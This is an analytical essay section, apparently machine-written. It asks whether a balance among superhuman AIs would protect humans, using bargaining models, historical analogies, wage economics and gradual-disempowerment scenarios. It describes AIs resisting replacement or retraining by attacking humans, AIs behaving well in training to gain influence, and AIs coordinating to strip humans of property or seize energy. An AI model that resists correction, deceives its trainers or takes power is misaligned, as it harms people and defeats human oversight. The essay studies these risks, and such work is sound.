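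But if the singleton goes bad, so does all of civilization. When a country adopts ruinous policies, its people can leave, its rivals can overtake it, and its neighbors offer examples of something better. Bostrom points out that a bad singleton would face none of these pressures, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever. An agreement among many parties could include checks against this, though those checks can also paralyze the agreement. Kokotajlo said he would like international control of AI to be a single authority only in the sense that the UN Security Council is one. Noah Weinberger, a political science student, replied that a treaty with real force is unlikely because each of the council's five permanent members can veto anything it dislikes.

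Bostrom thinks Earth's civilization will more likely than not end up as a singleton. He points to a long trend from bands of hunters to chiefdoms, nations and international organizations. The nuclear age is a partial exception. H. G. Wells predicted in 1914 that atomic bombs would lead to a world government, but none has appeared. A balance of power can therefore last for decades without a merger, at least when the weapons change slowly. Faster change would make the balance harder to keep and an agreement more attractive, but would leave less time to negotiate one.

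Such a bargain divides the world according to what each party could gain by fighting, so a party that cannot fight gets a share only if one of the others wants it to have one.

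## Would a balance among Powers protect humans?

Brown's argument works only if the Powers extend their restraint toward one another to humans, who are far too weak to take part in the contest. They might do so because they need human allies, fear weakening a law that protects them too, or profit from human work, and some might simply care about us.

### The casting vote

Suppose two Powers each have strength 10, humanity has strength 1, and any coalition with more than half of the total strength gets its way. Neither Power can win alone, because 10 is less than half of 21. Either Power can win with help from the other Power or from humanity, since 11 is more than half. So humanity is as useful an ally as a Power, even though it is only a tenth as strong.

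The Shapley value measures this kind of influence. It is the average amount a party adds to what a coalition can achieve when the parties join one at a time, in random order. In a vote, where a coalition either wins or loses, that is the share of orders in which the party turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Here, the second party to join always makes the coalition a winning one. Each party comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a value of one third.

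Small changes can reduce humanity's third to nothing.

| Strength of the Powers | Strength needed to win | Humanity's share of bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | more than 10.5 | 1/3 |
| 10 and 9.5 | more than 10.25 | 1/3 |
| 10 and 8 | more than 9.5 | 0 |
| 10, 10 and 10 | more than 15.5 | 0 |
| 10, 10, 10 and 10 | more than 20.5 | 1/5 |

If two Powers have strengths of 10 and 8, the stronger can beat everyone else combined, so there is no parity. Three equal Powers have parity, but any two of them can win without humans, and no single Power can win with only human help. Parity among the Powers is therefore not enough to give humans any influence.

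Human help matters only when it can break a near tie. With two Powers, the difference in their strength has to be smaller than humanity's strength. If the Powers grew until humanity's strength was 0.001 on the same scale, their strengths would have to match to within one part in ten thousand for human help to matter.

Even a third of the bargaining power would not make humans safe. Suppose any two of the three parties, humanity and two Powers, can agree to divide 100 units of resources between them. If the two Powers agree on 50 each, humanity can offer one of them 60 and keep 40. The Power left out can then offer humanity 50 to change sides. Whatever the division, some pair could do better by making a new deal. If each pair is equally likely to end up together, the Powers exclude humanity one time in three.

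The model also assumes that allies keep their promises. A Power that won with human help would then be ten times as strong as humanity and would no longer need its help. Humanity would also have to act as one, but some people might side with one Power and some with the other. The two Powers might find it easier to deal with each other than with humans. If they did go to war, the war could kill us even if our side won. But the model also leaves out any rules the Powers had agreed to follow and everything humans could offer besides strength.

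### Hanson's case for law

In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson (2009) says he asked his students what sort of future robots they would want. Most wanted weak ones that were stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. At a workshop after a Singularity conference, about two dozen experts were willing to accept very capable robots, but mostly agreed that they must have the right values.

Hanson thought both groups were worrying about the wrong thing. People who have to move abroad look for a country where their skills are in demand, goods are cheap and nobody is likely to rob or kill them. They don't look for one full of sickly, stupid people, or choose it by its answers to a survey on values. Hanson argued that we should likewise want robots to be productive and law-abiding, as long as they are not vastly more capable than we are. Once they are vastly more capable, we will be like people choosing a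 country to retire in, with little to sell and a need for neighbors who respect our property. He expected that world to be so rich that our "retirement income" would buy a comfortable place.

Hanson's argument depends on the robots using the same law among themselves as they use with us. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he repeats his advice from 2010 that humans and robots should share institutions for keeping the peace, and that we should make the distinction between "them" and "us" less prominent. In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky summarized Hanson's reasoning as being that AIs would not join forces to break our laws, because they would fear losing their own legal protection.

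*Might law save us from uncaring AI* describes law as a commitment by a very large group to defend anyone whom a stronger party tries to dominate. A majority of Powers could still agree to rob the humans, but even Powers that don't care about humans would have two reasons not to. First, the plotters would have to recruit a majority before anyone reported them, and everyone they approached would risk punishment by joining. Second, a successful robbery would make the next one easier to organize, and some of the robbers might be victims of that one.

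The second reason can be strong even if the added risk is small. Suppose humans own 1 percent of all wealth and equally rich Powers own the rest. If the Powers divided the humans' share equally, each would become about 1 percent richer. But if the precedent gave each Power an added 1 percent risk of later losing everything, the expected gain would disappear. In general, taking humanity's wealth increases a Power's expected wealth only if the added risk is smaller than humanity's share of the total. Unfortunately, humans start out owning almost everything. If they still owned half when the Powers became strong enough to take it, the precedent would have to add a 50 percent risk to deter them.

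Yudkowsky did not expect the precedent to worry the Powers. He told Hanson that AIs would have "no trouble coordinating to cut the legacy humans out of their legal systems". They could monitor all their investments at once and inspect their advisers' source code, so they could hold one another to a deal much more easily than people can. Hanson had argued in the same exchange that even completely selfish creatures can cooperate if they spend somewhat more on policing. That may be true, but the same policing would also help the Powers cooperate against us.

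The Powers could also easily define whom they were excluding. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* acknowledges that a clear boundary between humans and AIs would undermine both of its reasons for thinking law might protect humans. Everyone could guess which side the others would take, and robbing humans would look like a special case that threatened nobody else. Our treatment of animals supports this, since people have denied animals property rights throughout history without making one another's property less secure.

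The essay's remedy is to blur the boundary with many kinds of robots, human-robot mixtures, friendships and trade between the groups, and a single legal system for all of them. This resembles Brown's society of different kinds of transhuman minds. If there were a continuous range from ordinary people to Powers, anyone who proposed robbing those below a certain level would alarm those just above it. But this protection requires enough people to become uploads or enhance themselves to fill the range.

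Yudkowsky also compared what an unfriendly AI would gain from trade and from conquest. If it alone had nanotechnology, he thought sharing the technology and trading might be worth 10 to it, and taking over the universe 1,000. Hanson replied that an AI that believed it was in a total war would fight, but that expecting total war helps to cause one. He pointed out that most winners in our society compete within a system of peace and property and seldom hurt the losers much. Yudkowsky's figures describe a lone leader, so they don't apply directly to a balance among Powers. But several Powers acting together could take what humans own and still keep the benefits of law and trade among themselves.

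### Weak peoples between rival states

Rival states have often restrained one another at a weaker party's expense. In 1772, Russia, Prussia and Austria each took part of Poland, partly so that none of them would gain too much over the others. By 1795 they had divided the whole country. In the three-Power example, the strong parties can always make a deal without the weak one, as Russia, Prussia and Austria did over Poland.

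European states also made law among themselves that excluded others. At a conference in Berlin in 1884 and 1885, they agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, with no African representatives present. The rules helped them take most of the continent over the next thirty years without going to war with one another over it. Yudkowsky expected AIs to do something very close to this.

Playing rivals against each other has worked for a time. The Iroquois Confederacy in North America dealt with both Britain and France for decades, and each gave it gifts and trade to keep its goodwill. After Britain defeated France in 1763, it needed that goodwill much less and cut back the gifts. Twenty years later, Britain's peace treaty with the United States gave up land where Britain's Native allies lived and did not mention them.

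Other weak states survived because their neighbors wanted a buffer between them. Siam, now Thailand, lay between British and French colonies and remained independent, though it lost a great deal of territory to both. In 1839 the European powers guaranteed Belgium's neutrality, and the guarantee held for 75 years. When Germany invaded in 1914, Britain went to war, partly because it did not want a rival to control the coast opposite, and Belgium regained its independence after four years of occupation. Two Powers might likewise prefer that neither fortify the Earth. But an Earth without people would serve that purpose just as well, unless humans somehow helped to keep it neutral.

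The Foresight Institute offers the United States Constitution as a hopeful model for a world of many AIs. The Constitution sets institutions against one another so that none can become a tyrant, and the institute argues that any small player in such a system has an interest in preserving it. The Constitution restrained officeholders, but slavery continued for more than seventy years after it took effect because the people inside the system did not extend its protections to those they enslaved.

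The Portuguese Inquisition tests Hanson's mechanism more directly. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites its persecution of wealthy merchants of Jewish descent, who had to surrender everything they owned. Foreign merchants could not recover loans to debtors the Inquisition had imprisoned, so they became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchant. Robbing a minority did frighten other property owners, as Hanson would predict. But the confiscations continued because the Inquisition kept the money while merchants in general bore the cost.

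These cases are too few to show how often the weak survive, and humans would differ from these peoples in important ways. Conquerors usually wanted subjects to tax and put to work, so they had a reason to keep most of them alive. Powers might have no such reason, but they could also expand into space, which the rulers of Prussia couldn't. The cases show that a balance can last a long time without protecting anyone outside it, and that weak parties did better when a strong one had its own reason to want them to survive.

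### Trading with AIs

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, look for such a reason in trade. They focus on moderately powerful AIs, which might defeat humanity but couldn't be sure of doing so. Current law treats these AIs as the property of the companies that made them. A company would want to replace an AI that shared 40 percent of the company's goals with one that shared 80 percent. Once replaced, the old AI could no longer pursue its own goals, so it would have reason to resist.

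Salib and Goldstein represent the conflict with these payoffs:

| | AIs attack | AIs don't attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| **Humans don't attack** | humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

For humans, attacking includes switching the AIs off or retraining them. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and each ends up with 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would get if neither attacked. They get only one turn because the winner permanently disables the loser.

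Threatening to punish the AIs would not help, since they already expect humans to shut them down. The AIs would have little reason to believe a promise not to shut them down, because humans would give something up by keeping it and get nothing in return. A contract in which both sides agreed not to attack would not help either, because no court could enforce it after a successful attack.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. An AI could then sell a vaccine for computing time and use that time as it liked. In their model, a completed trade is worth 3 to each side. Without courts, a party that cheats gets 5 and its victim nothing, so nobody trades. With courts, cheating brings only 2, so both sides keep their word. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have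 gained from a successful surprise attack.

The calculation values a distant trade as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting later trades would generally just raise the number needed, but that holds only if the discount is very small. If each trade is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000. With billions of trades a year, the discount on each could be tiny, so the argument could still hold, but occasional trade with humans would not be enough.

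The model also gives an attacker a total of 5,000 whenever it attacks, as if it lost its earlier profits. In reality it would keep them, so only future trade holds an AI back. If only 1,000 useful trades remain, peace is worth another 3,000 and a successful attack 5,000, no matter how profitable the relationship has been so far.

This strengthens the main objection to the argument, which is that AIs will have less and less to gain from trading with us as they outgrow human help. Salib and Goldstein reply with comparative advantage. Their example is a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. An accountant would need a full hour and charge her $300. She hires the accountant anyway, because doing the work herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Similarly, an AI trying to find as many prime numbers as possible might pay people to maintain its machines,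 even if it could do the job better, so that it could use its computing power to find primes.

This works only if the AI is short of something that humans don't need. Human workers can save an AI computing power because people don't run on computer chips. But if energy is scarce, humans use up what the AI wants. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let people starve. They hope that a very capable AI would solve its energy problem, perhaps with fusion, and then be short of chips instead.

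Comparative advantage also leaves out robbery. It shows that the lawyer does better by hiring the accountant than by working without her, but not that hiring her is better for the lawyer than taking her house. According to *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, robbery is profitable when the value of the property, minus the cost of stealing it, exceeds what the owner would produce with it. If a town's workers would earn an AI 3 units a year, while the town's land and electricity would bring it 10, then taking the land and electricity is profitable if the robbery costs less than 7 units a year. Salib and Goldstein suggest raising that cost, for instance by preparing to cripple the production of advanced AI chips if AIs attack, which would hurt the AIs much more than people.

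Fear can cause a war even when trade is worth more than conquest. Suppose future trade is worth 6,000 to each side. An AI should attack if it thinks humans are more than 50 percent likely to attack. If trade is worth only 5,100, a risk of human attack above about 9 percent is enough. So as human help loses value, less suspicion is needed to start a war. Salib and Goldstein want humans to grant AIs the rights early, while humans could still dominate them, because giving up that advantage would show that humans meant to cooperate.

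Trade could also make the AIs more dangerous. An AI might use its earnings to become so strong that it no longer needed humans or feared them. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AIs any right to improve themselves, copy themselves or keep their activities private. They do not claim that their plan would protect us from the most powerful AIs. If the first candidates for rights were already that strong, they write, we would die whether or not we granted them rights.

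Brown's Powers might well be that strong, but the model treats all AIs as one player, and there would be several Powers. A Power that attacked humans would destroy trade that its rivals valued, which would give them a reason to object. But the Powers could trade with one another, and a Power would usually be a better customer than a person. A rival that got a tenth of a percent of its income from humans might complain about the attack or demand compensation, but it would be very unlikely to go to war.

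Peterson and colleagues also worry that human skills will have little or no economic value. They propose gradually giving people tradeable rights to unclaimed resources in space, so that people share in the growth even if nobody needs their work. This could make humans rich as long as the Powers respect property, but it would not make them do so, and a larger human share would give them more to steal.

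### If some Powers cared about humans

The answer changes if some Powers value human lives for their own sake, because those Powers might protect us even when doing so leaves them worse off. If the outcome depended only on a fight among equally strong Powers, at least half of them would have to protect humanity. Suppose each Power has strength 10 and humanity has strength 1. With three Powers, one protector and humanity would lose to the other two, 11 to 20, but two protectors and humanity would win, 21 to 10. With four Powers, two protectors would be just enough, because humanity's strength would break the tie.

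We need fewer protectors if most Powers are indifferent and would rather stay out of a fight. Suppose that among a hundred equal Powers, ten want to take the Earth apart, eighty don't mind either way, and ten want to protect us. The ten protectors can then match the attackers. The share of Powers we need on our side depends mainly on how many others would fight to get what we have.

A protector could also compensate the others for leaving us alone. Once Powers can build throughout the Solar System, this could take little of the protector's energy, because the Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. A Power that controlled 1 percent of the Sun's output could replace all the energy the others gave up by sparing the Earth with about one twenty-millionth of its own supply. But the early period is the most dangerous here too, because while the Powers are still confined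 to the Earth, its land and energy are nearly everything there is, and a protector with 1 percent of the resources couldn't compensate the rest.

If a Power protected humans out of generosity, other Powers could threaten humans to extract concessions from it. Giving in once would invite further threats. The protector might adopt a firm policy of never giving in, but humans would suffer if another Power tested that policy.

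A balance among Powers would not protect humans if one hostile Power could kill everyone before the others reacted. Unless the Powers protecting humans could prevent such an attack, humans would be safe only if every Power cared about them, or at least had no wish to harm them.

Whether humans are safer with many Powers than with one also depends on how many Powers must care about us for humanity to survive. Suppose there are six, and each has the same independent chance of caring about us. The table shows how humanity's chance of survival changes with the number that must care.

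| What survival requires | 5% chance each | 50% chance each | 90% chance each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single Power, which cares | 5% | 50% | 90% |
| At least one of six cares | 26% | 98% | almost 100% |
| At least four of six care | 0.01% | 34% | 98% |
| All six care | almost 0% | 2% | 53% |

Many Powers are much safer than one if a single protector is enough, but much more dangerous if all of them have to care about humans. If a majority must care, having more Powers helps when each will probably care and hurts when each probably won't. Brown's optimism about a world of many Powers is therefore most reasonable if defense is easy and space is open, because a few protectors could then keep us safe without giving up much.

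The table assumes the Powers' attitudes are independent. If a common design made them all alike, the last three rows would match the first.

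## Could humans lose out through competition alone?

Even if superhuman minds never attacked anyone, broke no laws and always respected human property, people could still lose nearly everything. If these minds work better than humans, copy themselves faster than humans reproduce and save more of what they earn, they may end up with almost all the land, energy and influence.

### Selection among colonists

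*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models this kind of competition among civilizations that spread from star to star. In the model, colonists settle at an "oasis", such as a star, build up resources and launch "seeds" toward other oases. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so it goes to whoever gets there first.

Some colonists might prefer to stay and enjoy their wealth. Others spend it on faster and tougher seeds, and their descendants reach the next oases first. After enough generations, everyone at the leading edge comes from a line of colonists who put speed above everything else. Hanson writes their choice as a maximization problem:

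maximize x/T, subject to G ≥ 1

Here x is the distance from a colony to its successors, T is the time between generations, and G is the average number of a colony's seeds that survive the trip. At the leading edge, G ends up at 1. If it were 2, colonists could give up the second successor to make the first arrive sooner, and whoever did so would take the lead. A frontier colony therefore uses everything it has to compete in the race, and may launch an enormous number of seeds and lose all but one.

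The colonists could save a lot of resources by agreeing to go slower. But Hanson told Wei Dai, another list member, that the resources needed to catch someone who broke such an agreement would grow roughly exponentially with their head start.

The result depends on colonists having varied or changeable values, acting independently and competing for many generations. *Space races*, a later paper on settling the universe quickly, points out that Hanson's settlers travel a short distance at a time and so go through many generations. Settlers who traveled much farther each time would go through few generations, leaving less opportunity for selection.

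Hanson's model also gives some hope to anyone who stays behind. Stragglers hurry to catch up with the frontier instead of starting slow projects, so they may leave vast resources untouched around a star like ours. But in two versions of the model, colonists should not leave home until growth there slows. If Powers followed that strategy, people would have to share the Solar System with them during its fastest growth.

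Six years later, in *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom considered what competition might do to minds. He imagined uploaded people who can rent mental skills from specialists. They might replace their own arithmetic with a better module, then their language, then their judgment about investments, becoming more competitive each time. Eventually, all that remains of an upload may be a very productive collection of modules, with no conscious person. Bostrom called such beings "mindless outsourcers" and imagined a society more complex than ours in which there was nobody whose welfare mattered.

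He also described a milder case in which minds remain conscious but give up play, humor and love because these take time away from work. Much of what people enjoy may have evolved to show off health, wealth or skill. If an auditor can certify those qualities more efficiently, the enjoyable displays no longer give a competitive advantage.

A mind that values happiness could respond by postponing it. It could work and save as much as its most ruthless rival, then spend its wealth on happiness once there was nothing left to compete for. It would lose little by waiting if the competition eventually ended. But it would have to keep its values through a long period in which they brought it no advantage, and every copy it made would have to keep them too.

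### Wages when workers can be copied

Bostrom returned to competition in *Superintelligence*, in a chapter on worlds where no single agent takes over. Software workers differ from humans mainly in how quickly their number can grow. A human accountant takes more than twenty years to raise and train, while an AI accountant takes minutes to copy. Owners have a reason to keep making copies as long as each one earns more than it costs to run, so wages fall until they roughly equal that cost. If running a copy costs $2 an hour, a human accountant of the same ability can't charge much more than $2. Cheaper chips will push that wage lower still, without necessarily making the human's rent and food any cheaper.

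*Could A Similar Fate Befall The Human Species?* reprints the chapter's comparison with horses. Carriages and plows made horses more useful, but cars and tractors later replaced horses. The number of horses in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s. Bostrom thought customers might still pay extra for human work, as they do for handmade goods, but he didn't know how common that preference would be.

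Horses never owned shares or voted, so the comparison fits people who live only on their wages better than it fits humanity as a whole. The economist Tyler Cowen rejects the comparison even for wage earners. In a talk quoted in *Superintelligence 17*, another installment of Grace's reading guide, he expects machines to go on making people more productive. His example is a doctor whose job sounded to him more like that of a therapist, friend and motivational coach. He thinks the people who work best with machines will become very rich and hire many others as personal servants. This could keep many people employed, but only while the rich prefer human servants to AI that does the same work better.

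Wages can rise even as labor's share of the economy falls. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* argues that labor's share will probably approach zero, but takes no position on whether wages will rise. If total wages fell from 60 percent of output to 1 percent while output per worker grew a hundredfold, the average wage would rise by about two thirds. If output per worker grew only tenfold, the average wage would fall by more than 80 percent.

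*Wages under superintelligence* gives a reason to expect wages to fall. Most human work requires capital, such as the truck a driver needs. If a superintelligence can earn more with every truck than a human can, it will outbid human drivers for all of them. People would then earn only what they could make without capital. The argument assumes that the superintelligence is better at using capital in every task and can always use more of it. But even on those assumptions, a person who owned a truck could rent it out at the high price, so people's incomes would depend much more on what they owned than on what work they could do.

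People without property would need help from others, and AIs' ability to copy themselves makes that help harder to arrange. Bostrom noted that if every new mind receives a payment from a common fund, the minds that copy themselves most will collect the most. An AI that doubled in number every week would have more than ten billion copies after 34 weeks. A government could instead require AIs to support the copies they make. Voting has the same problem, because a rich AI could legally win an election by paying to create more voters.

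Moving into space would only postpone the shortage. One participant in Grace's reading group observed that the volume of space a civilization can reach grows at most with the cube of time, whereas a population can grow exponentially. Between the hundredth and two-hundredth years of expansion at constant speed, the reachable volume grows eightfold, while a population that doubles every ten years grows about a thousandfold.

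### A smaller share of a larger economy

If wages disappear, people have to live on what they own. Suppose humans start with half of all wealth, and their holdings grow 20 percent a year while the whole economy grows 30 percent.

| Years | Economy | Human wealth | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 14 times as large | 6 times as large | 22% |
| 20 | 190 times as large | 38 times as large | 10% |
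| 50 | about 500,000 times as large | about 9,000 times as large | 0.9% |

After 20 years people are 38 times as rich but own only a tenth of the economy. Optimists stress the gain in wealth because living standards depend on what people can buy, not on their share of the economy. Someone with 38 times today's wealth could have better medicine, housing and entertainment than anyone has now. Pessimists stress the small share because influence depends on relative wealth. A party with a tenth of the resources can't outbid the rest for political support or decide what the economy builds.

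Relative wealth also matters for anything in fixed supply. If the price of land rises in step with the economy, it goes up 190-fold, so people with 38 times the wealth can afford only a fifth as much land as before. Food could become a serious problem for the same reason. Suppose a family spends 5 percent of its income on food, and food prices also keep pace with the economy. Food takes up 25 percent of the family's income after 20 years and all of it after 37. A tenfold improvement in farming would delay this by about 29 years. The optimists are therefore right about goods that factories can make in any quantity, but not about land and energy, unless people keep enough of both for their own needs.

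Human wealth might grow more slowly because people spend more. If capital earns 30 percent a year and its owners spend a third of the earnings, their wealth grows by 20 percent. But very rich people can spend a much smaller share. If they spent 1 percent, humanity would still own about 48 percent of the economy after 20 years.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, thinks thrift would not be enough. He compares humans who live on their capital to Europe's landed aristocracy, which owned most of the wealth and controlled governments when the Industrial Revolution began. Within 100 to 200 years, the aristocracy was a minor force. The new wealth was in factories and railways, and most of it went to the people who founded them.

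Millidge expects investors to have similar trouble when AI transforms the economy. They can't buy a share of everything, because many of the fastest-growing companies will be new, private and mostly owned by their founders. The people or AIs who run a company also understand it much better than its shareholders do, and can keep some of the gains for themselves. Even if only 1 percent of humanity's share went to AIs in each round of investment, the share would halve in about 70 rounds. Millidge thinks established owners usually capture less than half of the value of new growth. If humanity lost half its share each round, less than 1 percent of it would be left after seven rounds.

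But the aristocrats lost their position to other humans. When a founder gets rich at investors' expense today, humanity as a whole loses nothing. Humanity's share of wealth falls only if AIs can own what the investors fail to gain, so a law against AI property would in principle stop most of the loss. An AI might still control a company through a human figurehead, and countries that let AIs own businesses might grow faster than those that didn't. Millidge wants to prevent AIs from supporting themselves independently, which would also rule out the property rights that Salib and Goldstein hope will keep the peace.

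Grace is less worried in *Superintelligence 18*. She writes that biological humans would do well if they owned some capital, kept most of it from theft or trickery, and didn't let their own population grow too much, and she does not think the risks to these conditions are very large. Her installment on wages quotes a proposal for meeting the first condition, in which the government would buy every citizen a varied portfolio of shares at 18 and forbid them to sell it right away. Millidge agrees that people may live far better than they do now while their share shrinks. He and Grace disagree mainly about whether people can stay safe and comfortable for long after losing control.

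### Christiano's and Critch's stories

Owning shares does not help much if the owners can't tell how the company is using their money. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how people might lose control this way. It is much easier to train an AI to achieve something measurable than to achieve what people really want. Reported crimes are easier to measure than actual crime, and wealth on paper is easier to measure than control over resources. As AI gets better at hitting targets, the gap between what is measured and what people want grows. Police systems might lower the number of reported crimes by suppressing complaints. Investors might see their profits rise while their AI advisers trick them into thinking the money is doing good.

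People would notice some of these failures and fix them by choosing better measures. Eventually the system would become too complicated for them to check, and they would need AI to choose the measures too. Christiano thinks people might never all agree that things had gone wrong, since they really would be getting richer for a while. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

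His second story ends more violently. Some AIs might learn to seek influence for its own sake. They would do well in training, because pleasing the trainers is a good way to gain influence. At first they would be useful and harmless, but they would have less reason to behave once society depended too heavily on automation to recover from a widespread failure. A war or natural disaster might cause a few systems to fail, and others would then fail too. Christiano says both stories could happen if nobody learns to make AIs try to do what their operators want.

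Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, worries about competition regardless of what any particular AI intends. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he imagines software that helps managers run companies. Companies that let it make most of their decisions grow faster, so the others have to do the same. The automated companies, in mining, construction, robotics and electricity, begin to trade mainly with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs no human workers.

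People get cheap goods and generous severance pay, so it is hard to show in court that the companies are doing harm. By the time people realize that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then changes the details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate and governments demand detailed reports, but some countries attract business by loosening the rules and the others have to loosen theirs. Both versions end the same way as the original. He calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that tends toward the same result no matter who carries out each step. Making one company's AI safe would not stop it, because a less careful company could take that company's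 place. Critch therefore wants to reduce the competitive pressure as well as make individual AIs safe.

In his fastest version, three automated organizations hold a balance of power while covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. To avoid a war, they agree to divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors. Humanity dies even though the agreement holds.

In reply to Critch, Christiano asked where a well-aligned company would go wrong. Such a company could automate fully, trade with the web and produce as efficiently as anyone else, while still spending the proceeds on what its shareholders wanted, which presumably includes breathable air. This is a strong objection to the idea that efficiency alone would kill people, but it has less force against damage that no single company causes. If each of a thousand companies does a thousandth of the harm to the atmosphere,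 a company that stops on its own loses business and saves almost nobody. Its shareholders would need a government to restrain the other 999.

### Gradual disempowerment

Whether governments would do this is a main subject of *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the fullest account so far. The paper argues that humanity could permanently lose control even if AI improves in small steps and no AI ever tries to seize power.

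Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work and thought, so they do badly if people do badly. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering, and that we easily overlook it because we have never lived without it.

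In the United States, wages make up about 60 percent of economic output, and consumer spending about 70 percent. Companies pay people to work, then make what those people want to buy. If AI does the work, most of the money no longer goes to workers, and companies have less reason to produce for them. Competition would push companies to replace workers with AI, which is easy to copy, needs no rest, and isn't subject to minimum wages or payroll taxes. Managers who insist on checking each AI decision will be slower than rivals who don't. And once people expect AI to take over a profession, fewer will spend years training for it, which makes the profession even more dependent on AI.

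Governments have needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues, following the historian Charles Tilly, think this need helped bring about public education and broader political rights. A government that got its revenue from taxing AI companies and had automated its police and army would lose much of its reason to listen to its citizens. Countries that depend on oil revenue are a rough comparison. Many are dictatorships, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is one. Retired people also have a lot of political influence in most democracies despite doing little paid work. Norway and the influence of retired people both suggest that established institutions can outlast the need that helped create them, although workers have reason to support retired people because they have retired relatives and expect to grow old themselves.

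A less familiar argument concerns culture. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI can now express, recommend and respond to ideas too. Once machines can keep an idea going among themselves, it no longer needs human followers to survive. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in training data, and later models from other companies could easily imitate it. The harm was small, but the personality spread partly because machines could reproduce it.

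Normally, people would expect each of the three systems to correct the others. Voters could tax AI companies, for instance. But the companies could use their growing wealth to influence voters and politicians, which would bring them more wealth. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live well but lose their influence, as in the 38-fold calculation. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer afford necessities because AIs outbid them for land, energy and materials. The first could lead to the second, since people without influence couldn't stop prices from rising.

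*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, goes further. He thinks this process is the default outcome even if developers learn to align AI with its users, and that humans would be unlikely to survive it for long. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes the paper as useful in a more limited way, as an account of how competition makes misaligned AI and concentrated power more dangerous, and particularly praises its point about culture.

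The main disagreement is about how much aligned AI would help. If every person had a loyal and very capable adviser, the advisers should see the problem coming and help people organize against it. In the discussion of Mowshowitz's post, one reader answered that even complete technical success would leave us with no plan for what to do next. Another thought corrigibility, meaning that an AI accepts correction from humans, was relevant to exactly this problem. But a corrigible AI obeys its operator. If a company tells its AI to replace the staff, the AI does so, and the staff's own loyal AIs can only advise them on how to respond. Aligned AI would make an agreement easier to design and monitor, but people would still have to want one enough to give up an advantage.

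*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces one path from capable AI to widespread use, then to lost jobs, and finally to people who can't afford to live. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come late in that chain, through managing how AI enters society and making sure that people's needs are met. This makes the problem more ordinary than it sounds, because governments already know how to send people money, but it is still unclear why they would keep sending it.

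*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) rightly criticizes the gradual scenarios for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people steadily lose power. Mass unemployment caused by AI might bring down governments or destroy the market for what AI companies sell, and either could interrupt AI progress. Protests against data centers could interrupt it much earlier. An interruption would give people time to change course, but a collapsing economy would also be dangerous and might lead rival governments to rely on AI even more.

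The same dependence makes the danger hard to see in advance. People keep their wages and bargaining power as long as AI needs them for some essential work, but they could lose both quickly once the last of that work is automated. They would therefore need to secure a share of the wealth, or limits on what AIs may own, while their work is still valuable and such rules seem least urgent.

### Keeping up by becoming Powers

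Brown's society contained several kinds of transhuman minds, some of which had once been ordinary people. If humans could improve as fast as AIs, they would not need anyone's protection. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) predicts that even in a gradual takeoff, unaided humans would eventually be unable to keep up with AI thinking. Control would then have to pass to uploads, trusted AIs, or both. Several such systems might balance one another, "at least for a while".

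Hanson has given the most detailed account of what a world of uploads might be like, first in a 1994 essay and then in his book *The Age of Em* (2016). Employers would copy the people who were best at each job, so most uploads would descend from fewer than a thousand humans. Competition among the copies would push their wages down to about the cost of running them. The economy might double every month or so. Ordinary humans could not compete for jobs, but they would own most of the capital at the start and could live well on it. They would have to invest it early, because with monthly doubling, anyone who kept their savings in cash for a year would end up with about one four-thousandth of their former share of the economy.

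Uploads might not have lives that many people would choose. According to *Superintelligence 18*, Bostrom expected employers to make copies for a single task and switch them off afterward, and expected competition to favor minds that liked working all the time. By itself, uploading would keep only a few human minds in the economy, and they would face the same pressure toward subsistence wages as any other software.

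An upload who wanted to become a Power would also have to become far more intelligent, and Yudkowsky doubted that a person could survive this. He wrote to den Otter in March 2000 that studying how minds work had changed him so much that a sudden dose of the same knowledge would shred someone else's personality. He thought a person could build new habits and motives to replace the old ones if the changes came gradually, but he saw a serious risk of insanity if several came at once. He also mentioned anosognosia, a condition in which brain damage paralyzes a limb and leaves the patient unable to recognize the paralysis. Such patients invent excuses for not moving the limb and get angry when anyone corrects them. An upload who damaged his own judgment might likewise fail to notice the damage.

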